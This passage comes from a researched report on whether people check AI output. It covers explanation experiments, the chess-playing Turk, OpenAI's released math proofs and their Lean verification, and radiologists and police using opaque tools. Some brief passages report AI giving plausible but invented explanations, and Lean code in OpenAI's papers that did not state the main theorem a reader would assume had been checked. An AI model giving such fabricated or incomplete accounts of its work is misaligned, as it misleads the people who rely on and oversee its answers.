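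In the second experiment, people were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. In the neutral version, 91% clicked for one after a disagreement and 79% after an agreement. In the moral version the figures were closer (87% and 85%), though this difference between the versions could be due to chance. Disagreement is a sensible reason to ask for an explanation, but it won't prompt a person who has made the same mistake as the AI to ask for one.

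People who wanted an accurate understanding were also more likely to click, with the odds roughly tripling for each extra point on a seven-point scale. People who wanted to defend their own judgement were less likely to click. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of defensiveness was associated with odds less than half as high. People were more defensive in the moral version. These are correlations, and clicking is only a first step in scrutiny, since participants had no way to overrule the AI.

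Some people may prefer not to know how an AI decides. In two other experiments in the dissertation, 5,639 participants could decide on a charitable donation themselves or delegate the decision. They delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person, and felt less responsible if they did. When the donation was real, they also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's abilities in ways that helped justify delegating. Hüholt suggests that opacity makes this easier, although the experiments did not vary how opaque the AI was. If so, people may sometimes credit AI with special abilities because they want to delegate, in which case they would not welcome an explanation.

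### Explanations that reassure

Much early research examined whether explanations increase trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or unreliable graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read that a statistical procedure, using "an expectation maximization algorithm", had corrected for bias. A third group got this explanation along with the original grades and the adjustments.

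The explanations made little difference to learners who received roughly the grade they expected. Among those who did worse than expected, trust averaged 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 6 without an explanation, 3.72 with the description of the procedure, and 2.77 with both the description and the numbers.

A designer who wanted trust would choose the middle version, which restored it, although few learners could have tested that version's claim about expectation maximization. Anyone could compare the original grades with the final one and use them to contest it, but showing the original grades removed the gain in trust. Kizilcec suggests that the numbers confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The groups were small, and he did not record whether anyone contested a grade.

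An explanation may not need much content to be reassuring. In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, a stranger asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the stranger had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request. That rose to 93% when the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, and 94% when the stranger mentioned being in a rush.

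In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried something similar with a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten who saw real explanations chose it, and so did four of the ten who saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Both kinds of explanation also produced similar levels of trust.

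Each group had only ten people, so a gap of four to none would appear about 9% of the time even if empty explanations had no effect. The explanations also weren't completely empty, because they said the recommended meal would give the best result. Someone who chose the salad may have believed this claim, and it is debatable whether giving a dieter a meal she dislikes is a mistake.

Bad explanations can also make people trust an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with plausible but bogus explanations.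 The results may differ partly because people can judge whether an explanation of a picture or a song makes sense, but few can judge how an app calculates nutritional needs.

An explanation can also go unnoticed. In July 2026, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) recruited 270 American Reddit users for *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* and showed them an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, a panel headed "Why this analysis" gave a brief rationale for the assistant's output.

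The rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent (standardised effect −0.018, p = .77) or change how able, honest or well-meaning people thought it was. About a quarter of the people who had the panel said the AI had given no explanation, so some had probably overlooked it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a few reasons are enough to impress users, at least in a brief first encounter. Mao and colleagues did not ask whether the assistant seemed mysterious or record whether anyone checked its claims.

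### When seeing the workings hides the mistake

Checking a model requires noticing its errors, which trust scores don't measure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments to test whether people notice them. A total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight it gave each feature of an apartment, while others saw only its predictions. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

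People who saw a simple two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely, even though the model was generally more accurate than they were. The researchers also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model overpriced. People who saw the formula were *less* likely to correct these predictions.

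The later experiments suggest that seeing the formula distracted people rather than making them trust the model too much. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms.

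Understanding a model is therefore different from noticing that it has failed in a particular case. The formula made the model less opaque, but users also had to look at the apartment to notice a mistake. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms anyway.

### The path through the maze

Explanations helped more in experiments where they made the AI's errors easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four possible exits was the true exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

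On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following the path to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze alone, but it saves hardly any work on a small one.

The researchers then gave another group the same path in words ("left, left, up, right, down..."). The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but people had to trace them square by square. This group accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

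In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject an answer once they can see that it is wrong, but the blue line works more like an error message than an explanation. Software that can detect when its path crosses a wall could withhold the answer.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, so their result is better evidence than Shaw and Nave's that money alone can make people more careful.

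They conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend, and that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took as long as doing the task. In one of these experiments, people answered questions about a passage with help from written explanations that took about as much effort to read as the passage itself.

The mazes are a favourable case for explanations, though, because the highlighted path always revealed the mistake and anyone can recognise a wall. An explanation of a medical diagnosis may omit the crucial fact, or include it in a form only a specialist would question.

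### What a check costs

An explanation can affect how closely users check an AI system's output by changing how much work checking takes or how likely they think an error is.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give under a 40-page lease. The chatbot gets such questions wrong 10% of the time, and a mistake would take her 300 minutes to sort out. Reading the whole lease would take 60 minutes and catch any error. If the chatbot quotes the relevant clause and gives the page number, she can check it in two minutes, but this catches only 80% of errors because another clause may contain an exception.

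| What comes with the answer | Time to check | Average time saved by checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 minutes | 0.10 × 300 = 30 minutes | No |
| A paragraph of reasons without a page number | 61 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| The quoted clause and its page number | 2 minutes | 0.10 × 0.80 × 300 = 24 minutes | Yes |

In general, checking is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the check would catch, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the effort of checking. Higher stakes can justify a slow check. If the tenant would lose more than 600 minutes to a mistake, reading the entire lease would be worth her time even without an explanation.

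But the tenant has to guess the value of *p*. Suppose the chatbot adds a fluent account of tenancy law to the quoted clause, and she now believes that it makes a mistake only once in 200 answers. She expects the two-minute check to save her 0.005 × 0.80 × 300 = 1.2 minutes, so she skips it, even though the real error rate is still 10%. An explanation that gives her a feeling of understanding can therefore discourage an easy and worthwhile check.

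Perceived mystery could affect either side of this calculation. A tenant in awe of the chatbot may think errors are very rare, or she may assume that an ordinary person couldn't check its work. Telling her how chatbots make mistakes would correct the belief that errors are rare, but it wouldn't show her which answers are wrong. This may be why Puppart and Aru's text made students more doubtful without making them better at telling which answers were wrong. A page number, by contrast, lets her check a particular answer.

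People don't actually make these calculations, and they don't always check an answer even when checking is easy. Checking an answer to Shaw and Nave's bat-and-ball question takes one addition, but people have little reason to do it if "10 cents" already seems right.

Designers can instead make people stop and think. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used methods such as making people wait to see an AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well reject the most effective one.

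### Reasons written by chatbots

A chatbot can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a false one. Unlike the highlighted path in the maze, this explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the facts in it may be invented. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained every answer, and people still accepted most of the wrong ones. Because there were no unexplained answers to compare, the experiments can't show whether the explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

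Some chatbots display a long account of their reasoning before they answer. If people treat this text like the written directions through the maze, few will trace it step by step, and its length may make the chatbot seem thorough. A short calculation is easier to use. If a chatbot had written out "$1.10 + $0.10 = $1.20", the user could have seen the error in the bat-and-ball answer.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. A designer who removes such conflicts to polish a chatbot's explanations could therefore remove a useful warning. The review also cites evidence that explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable, but it describes the results for AI-assisted decisions as mixed overall.

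Citations seem the most promising kind of explanation for factual answers, because the user can compare the claim with something the chatbot did not write. But they help only if the user opens the source. The lawyers who cited six invented cases in a court filing had the case names and would have discovered the problem if they had looked one up.

Explanations may also make people who resist medical AI because it seems opaque more receptive to it, but that is different from making them more careful with its advice.

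### Designs that make or unmake magic

Designers influence how mysterious a product seems long before anyone asks for an explanation. In *(Un)making AI Magic*, Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) used the 52 student projects from TU Delft to identify seven design principles. Three of them make AI seem more magical:

- **Stage magic** hides the technology behind a smooth experience, as with a car that opens its rear door when the owner approaches with shopping.
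- **Magic metaphors** borrow from familiar stories. One team based a hotel lantern on a device from *Harry Potter* that captures light and returns it.
- **Supernatural AI** presents the system as a being with extraordinary powers, such as an understanding of what a therapy client is going through.

Two other principles make AI seem less magical. Designers can *manifest mechanisms* by showing what a product is doing behind the scenes. One team built a health mirror with controls on the front for the user and more on the back that let a second person secretly influence the recommendations. Designers can also *materialise beliefs* by building an object that exposes an assumption about AI, such as a digital newspaper with a dial that changes an article's political slant, so readers can see the same facts presented as a different story.

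*Play with AI* can make a system both less and more magical, because users learn its limits by experimenting with it and then enjoy using what they have learned. The last principle, *presume AI*, covers products where AI is an assumed part of the background and is made neither more nor less magical.

Lupetti and Murray-Rust don't want designers to remove all enchantment. They compare honest enchantment to a cartoon, which people can enjoy without believing the characters are alive. They observe that when a project combined enchantment and disenchantment, the disenchanting features tended to dominate. They based their principles on the literature and on the students' pictures, descriptions and other project materials. They did not measure how users reacted, so their taxonomy is a source of hypotheses about users.

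Other experiments have tested parts of it. Tully and colleagues came closest to testing magic metaphors when they tried a magical sales pitch for AI-generated music, but the pitch did not make people more eager to use it. The fake brain scanner resembled both stage magic and supernatural AI, but that study had no comparison group.

Manifesting mechanisms has the most evidence, because Lupetti and Murray-Rust connect it with research on explainable AI. The apartment and maze experiments suggest that it matters which mechanism people see, since seeing a formula distracted them from an unusual apartment but seeing a path helped them find a wall. The health mirror instead reveals that somebody else has an interest in the recommendation, which could give users a reason to be suspicious even if they learn nothing about how the software works.

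The newspaper dial is harder to match with an experiment. Readers might learn from it to look for slant in other AI-written articles, or they might enjoy the demonstration and keep reading as before.

Play has a mixed record. Practice with chatbots may have helped the French pupils in the workshop, but at least one user who played with the random mood meter saw a pattern that was not there. Play is more likely to reveal a system's limits when failures are obvious. In the TU Delft project that represented this principle, users trained a coffee maker, a toothbrush and a blender to respond to sounds they made up. If the blender starts when someone calls the coffee maker, users can see the mistake without an explanation.

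## When does mystery make people more suspicious or more curious?

Many of the people described so far accepted things they could not explain. But mystery can also lead people to investigate, as a famous chess-playing machine did for more than half a century, or put them off a technology altogether.

### The chess-playing Turk

In 1770 the Hungarian baron Kempelen built a large figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a wooden cabinet and played chess. It nearly always won. The showman Johann Maelzel later bought it and toured the United States with it. Edgar Allan Poe went to see it many times and wrote an essay arguing that a man was hiding inside. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the essay.

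Before each chess game, Maelzel unlocked the cabinet's doors in turn, held a candle behind the machinery and wheeled the cabinet around. According to Poe, spectators were generally sure they had seen every part of it at the same time, and dismissed the idea of a hidden person as preposterous. They believed they had scrutinised the machine, although Maelzel chose what they saw and in what order.

Some people kept looking for the trick. A pamphlet printed in Paris in 1785 proposed that a dwarf worked the Turk, hiding his legs in hollow cylinders and his body under its robes while the doors were open. A book published in Dresden in 1789 proposed a tall, thin boy in a drawer. The inventor ended that discussion by letting people examine the top of the cabinet. Others suspected a magnet, but Maelzel was willing to leave a powerful lodestone on the cabinet throughout the show. An anonymous writer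 in Baltimore came closest to the truth, describing at length how partitions shifted to make room for a person.

The mystery clearly attracted these investigators. But Poe says the most common opinion, held even by people of mechanical genius, was that the Turk was purely a machine. The investigators also look more typical than they were because they left books and pamphlets.

### Poe's case for a hidden player

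Poe was right that a person was inside, but his reasons vary a great deal in quality.

Poe was most confident about one of his worst arguments, which compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He could imagine a mechanism carrying out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last. In chess, no move has to follow any other, and the opponent's choices keep interrupting the sequence. Poe thought this proved that a mind controlled the Turk, even before anyone inspected it. But a machine only needs a rule for choosing among the legal moves, and it can treat each of the opponent's moves as new data, as modern chess programs do.

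Poe also argued that a true machine would always win, because anyone who could make a machine win one game could use the same principle to make it win every game. But chess programs lost to good players for decades. People make a similar mistake today if they assume that a system that gets one answer wrong must be useless.

Poe's observations were much better than his theory. When Maelzel wound up the machine, the key didn't sound as if it were turning a spring or a weight. Mirrors inside the figure seemed to make a few pieces of machinery look like many. The Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was easy. A designer imitating thought would have had it do this when the move was hard, but a man inside might have been too busy then to work the eyes.

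Poe also studied the order in which Maelzel opened the doors. Maelzel sometimes varied it, for example by opening the drawer first, but he never opened the main compartment before pulling out the drawer and closing the back door of the small cupboard. According to Poe, opening it sooner would have exposed the hidden man's legs or body. Poe saw that the small variations strengthened his case, because an unchanging routine might just have been habit. But he had worked out the hiding place partly from the routine, which weakens his case because the two were bound to fit to some extent.

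The simplest evidence concerned a man named Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and had no obvious job except packing and unpacking the machines. People often saw him just before and after a performance but never during one. When he fell ill in Richmond, the chess performances stopped until he recovered. Some other task might explain why Maelzel needed him, but not why he always disappeared during games. People could notice this without understanding the machine. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published that June, cited it as corroboration.

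Poe also described an experiment. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel copied each move from one board to the other. About two seconds before the Turk's arm moved, its left shoulder stirred. Poe told opponents to quickly take back their own move when they saw this. The arm would stay still, he wrote, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet copied the change. That would mean somebody other than Maelzel was watching the opponent's board.

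This is a clever test because the two explanations predict different results and any opponent could try it. But Poe gives it as instructions and does not describe a game in which it worked. According to later accounts of the Turk, the hidden player followed the game from underneath the board, using magnets in the chessmen, and could not see the opponent's table. If so, Poe may have described what he expected to happen. The lodestone on the cabinet would also have misled everyone who took it as proof that the machine contained no magnets.

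### Unease about black boxes

Poe responded to a mystery by going back to look again, but many people respond by staying away. *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms* (Jones, 2026) argues that people don't trust AI because they don't understand it. Jones contrasts AI with familiar tools such as a car, which starts when the driver turns a key. But most drivers can't explain how an engine works, and Weber's passengers couldn't explain the streetcar, so familiarity may reassure people more than understanding does.

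Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found something similar in medicine. People felt they understood a human doctor's decisions better than an AI's, but this was partly an illusion. A patient can't see how a dermatologist's brain recognises a cancerous mole, but she may think she understands it because she is human too and has looked at moles herself. On this view, AI seems especially opaque partly because people overestimate how well they understand one another.

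Jones adds that we can at least ask a person "why?" This helps if the doctor's answer gives the patient something to check, such as the width of the mole, but it helps less if the doctor only says that the mole looked suspicious. A patient who refuses an AI's diagnosis because it is unexplained, then accepts a doctor's unexplained diagnosis, has not scrutinised either one.

More recent evidence suggests that this reluctance depends on the task. Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people with low AI literacy were usually keener on AI than people with higher literacy, but not for a group of tasks that included analysing medical test results. The two lines of research, which share an author, may therefore be compatible, although one tested what people know about AI and the other asked how well they feel they understand a diagnosis.

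Errors can also put people off using algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported what they called algorithm aversion, which Jones describes as a preference for flawed human judgement over an algorithm's, particularly after people see the algorithm make even one mistake. Jones thinks we forgive people more easily because we understand their mistakes, whereas we expect machines to be logical and feel betrayed when they fail.

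When people abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail, they are reacting more to the failure than to mystery, since they could abandon a simple formula for the same reason. The two could still be connected. Someone who thinks an algorithm has extraordinary powers has more confidence to lose when it makes an ordinary mistake, and someone who can't see why it went wrong can't tell which of its other answers to doubt.

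Experiments published in 2026 show that people don't automatically develop such aversion. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even when feedback after every question exposed its mistakes. In Hüholt's donation experiments, people delegated the decision to an AI more often than to another person. Neither study repeated the 2015 research, so they don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that chatbot users will become suspicious after seeing a few errors.

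Jones gives other reasons for distrust that have little to do with understanding. Teachers and lawyers may resist a tool that imitates their work because it threatens their sense of what makes them valuable. People who were treated badly by earlier data systems, perhaps in hiring or credit scoring, may be wary of the next one. Their distrust can be reasonable even if they never test the system, because an individual applicant may have no way to do so.

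Refusing a system still has a different result from checking it. In the earlier example of three users, someone who refused to use the AI would get 60 of the 100 questions right, while the selective checker would get 88.4. The refuser accepts none of the AI's wrong answers, so an experimenter who counted only those would rate her the most careful user. She also learns nothing about where the AI is weak. In Seibel and Maier's model, threat leads to avoidance, which has the same results.

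### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems, and mathematicians had to decide what to do with them. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

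OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or correct statements. Cornell University mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more.

According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, a group whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The group said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and called the release a display of power. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement. These objections concern how the company behaved and would apply even if every proof were perfect. A mathematician could also sign such a statement and still check the proofs for errors.

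Others worried about the workload. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, says that more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and that the work of checking was falling on everyone else. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. A specialist could easily need longer than that to read a single result.

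### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians could check proofs with Lean, a kind of tool most AI users lack. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to judge whether the writing sounds convincing.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents errors, and how Lean works is a better reason to trust it. One error caused all three withdrawals, so they count as roughly one case, and more than half of all the papers lacked code.

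A person still has to check that Lean has proved the right statement. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a properly written statement, but will reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

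In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have thought Lean had checked the main theorem.

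Comparing the statements is usually easy for an expert, but sometimes it takes a lot of work. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, understanding the statement required about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thought the best evidence for the definitions was that the proof had worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

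Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most people who ask a company for the means to check its work are in a weaker position than Buzzard.

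In November, he wrote that many of OpenAI's papers had not yet been through all the tests he recommended, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

### Is a computer's certificate enough?

In the essay Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He wants mathematicians to remain sceptical until they have studied a proof and convinced themselves, because he sees scepticism as how they learn. Someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times, for example, will come to see why it can't be done. Someone who relies on a certificate that the claim is true misses that experience.

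Friedman also describes explaining a problem to a famous mathematician, who saw within one conversation what Friedman and his adviser had taken months to work out. Such people can seem to have supernatural powers, but Friedman attributes the speed to years of forming mental pictures and testing them. He could reach this explanation because he had worked on the problem himself and knew how much effort the answer took, although in Gell's theory this kind of knowledge makes people more open to enchantment.

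Nobody has time to be this sceptical about everything. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify every result. Long before AI, mathematicians relied on one another's proofs without reading them. A Lean certificate is a much better authority than a colleague's reputation, because anyone with the skill and a large enough computer can rerun the check. Friedman is right that such a check doesn't produce understanding, but a person who only needs to use a theorem can often do without it.

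### A video from every author

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading computer science conference. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The conference's committee worried that such authors would give talks and then be unable to answer basic questions.

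For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore required a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every submission. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that a listed author must present the video in person and that the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Authors may use AI to make the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

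The video tests whether an author understands the paper, not whether the theorem is true. How well someone explains a proof doesn't show whether it is correct. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow welcomes the extra work this makes for people who generate papers with a few prompts, but worries that judging by video will hurt non-native English speakers. The rule makes most sense as a way to find someone who can answer for the work, so that a reviewer who doubts a step can ask a person who should know.

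Watching the videos would also take a lot of time. The public list of STOC submissions for 2027 has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, and the committee expects them to be most useful when someone suspects that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. So a video may get the most attention when a reviewer is already suspicious.

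### What turns curiosity into a test

Mystery seems to have done more to attract investigators to the Turk than to OpenAI's proofs. Poe greatly admired Babbage's calculating machine, but he thought he could see in principle how it worked and made no attempt to expose it. He kept returning to the exhibition hall to see the Turk. Mathematicians check important proofs whoever wrote them, and would have wanted to check OpenAI's even if a graduate student had posted them. Mystery can influence what people examine, but whether they then find anything out depends on more practical conditions.

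One factor is skill. It took a Lean expert to see that a harmless-looking line about natural numbers allowed zero. The person who tested the random mood meter with "father" and "trust" was also curious, but did not know how easily two words could mislead. The skill need not be technical, though. People in Richmond could notice that Schlumberger was missing without knowing anything about gears.

Access and who controls it matter just as much. Maelzel opened the machine's doors for everyone, but he chose the order and kept the audience behind a rope. Poe had an advantage because he could keep coming back to watch for things Maelzel had not planned to show. The mathematicians had the full text of OpenAI's proofs, which was all they needed to look for mistakes. They did not have the model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*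 (2026) reports objections to that. Without the model, outsiders can test whether a proof is right but not how often the model fails. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, but it listed only 372 successes or partial successes, so readers can learn little about what happened on the others.

Investigators also need a test that is easy enough to be worth doing. AI has changed mathematics most by making such tests easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers in Lean. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), a mathematician in Guadalajara describes asking AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including a 2023 paper of his own that he had long been unsure about. He checked each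 flag himself and confirmed all five, though this doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

Castillo-Ramirez used a system he couldn't fully explain to find errors in people's work, then checked the system. Checking took little effort because each flag pointed to a particular place in a proof, as a page number does for the tenant with a long lease.

The condition most often missing is a reward for finding faults. Poe wrote an article about the Turk for his magazine, and other investigators sold pamphlets. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones. Mathematicians who find an error in someone else's paper usually get little reward. Castillo-Ramirez says that such errors are rarely corrected in public and that specialists in the area pass the corrections on by word of mouth. A newcomer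 who reads the paper has no way of knowing that anyone checked it.

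## How do professionals oversee systems they cannot explain?

The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proofs were mostly volunteers, but in hospitals and police forces, questioning a program's output is often part of somebody's job. These professionals have training, records to consult and a duty to get the answer right, so they should be better placed than ordinary users to check a system nobody has explained to them. Two long field studies of such professionals found that opacity more often led them to ignore or replace a system's output than to defer to it. In the British Post Office scandal, by contrast, courts relied on figures from ordinary accounting software to convict hundreds of people.

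### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists, doctors who diagnose from medical images, at a teaching hospital in a large American city. The fieldwork began in January 2019 and lasted ten months, with more than 500 hours of observation, over 1,000 documented diagnoses and 33 interviews.

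Three departments used AI: chest radiologists to look for lung cancer, breast radiologists to look for breast cancer, and pediatric radiologists to estimate "bone age", which helps show whether a child is growing normally. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists had to reach their own judgement before they looked at the AI's.

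In most cases the tool and the radiologist disagreed. The chest and breast tools often marked spots the radiologist had not flagged, and sometimes left out ones the radiologist had. The bone-age tool produced figures such as "11 years 8 months", although radiologists normally worked in whole years. These disagreements made the radiologists less certain. One pediatric radiologist wondered, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages." Another, frustrated with the tool, called it "a mystery", and her department rarely used its results.

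Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's results. When the tool marked an unexpected spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One doctor overruled one of three unexpected marks and accepted the other two. Another recognised two marked spots as normal bone.

The radiologists could check an answer without knowing how the tool had reached it. They examined the patient's lung again, which was enough to judge whether a marked spot was a nodule, a small lump that might be cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists learned nothing about the neural network.

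The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them, which one of them called "blowing off" the results. The pediatric radiologists went back to the same x-ray and textbook and seldom changed their minds. Lebovitz and colleagues say that professionals who don't question an AI may blindly accept or blindly ignore it, but nearly all their examples from these two departments are of people ignoring it.

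### Why only one department questioned the results

Awe can't easily explain why some departments examined AI results more closely than others. Radiologists in all three departments had similarly positive attitudes to AI, and the pediatric department had been eager to try its tool. One chest radiologist called the lung tool "mission-critical", and her department examined the results most closely.

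Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other reasons, the first of which is time. Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Spending one more minute per patient on the AI's marks would have added over an hour and a half to the day. The chest radiologists were also under pressure, but they thought the extra time was worth it.

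The second is how much evidence was available. A chest scan is a long series of thin slices that a radiologist can view from several directions and at different contrasts. A bone-age assessment relies on one x-ray of a hand, so a pediatric radiologist who doubted the AI had little else to examine.

The third reason is how useful the tool seemed. Chest radiologists had seen theirs find nodules they had overlooked, while breast radiologists had spent years looking at their tool's marks on harmless tissue. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how often each tool was wrong at this hospital, so the lung tool may have been better. With only three departments, which differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell how much each reason mattered.

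It is also unclear whether the chest radiologists' extra work made their diagnoses more accurate, since the researchers lacked full records of what later happened to patients. Ignoring the AI may sometimes have led to unnecessary follow-up. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back about a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged from the new images that it was harmless.

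A better explanation might have helped the pediatric department. Its radiologists wanted to know whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. The hospital had not installed software that could have mapped which parts of the x-ray most affected the result.

### The police officers who replaced the predictions

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a 31-month study of the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS). CAS divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely in the coming week. An earlier version of the study, in Waardenburg's 2021 thesis *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, draws on 33 formal interviews and 565 hours of observation between October 2016 and April 2019, mostly at one police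 station.

Data scientists in a distant building had developed CAS, and police managers used its predictions to decide where to send patrols. Intelligence officers worked between the two groups. They had previously done low-status work looking things up in databases, but the police now expected them to explain to the managers why CAS had predicted a crime.

At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a long list. They had to select timeframes from a menu 168 times a week, and the managers showed little interest in the result. The officers then asked the data scientists why particular squares on the map turned red. They received a list of the model's variables, but it did not show which ones had mattered for a given square. One officer said that even knowing the top three would be something.

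Next, the officers looked for their own explanations by searching police records and asking patrol officers about the locks, street lighting and residents in the areas concerned. They cut the average list from 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as possible suspects. The managers liked the edited lists much better. When the station won a national award for a 47% fall in burglaries, the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But crime might have fallen for other reasons, and the officers were already editing the algorithm's predictions heavily.

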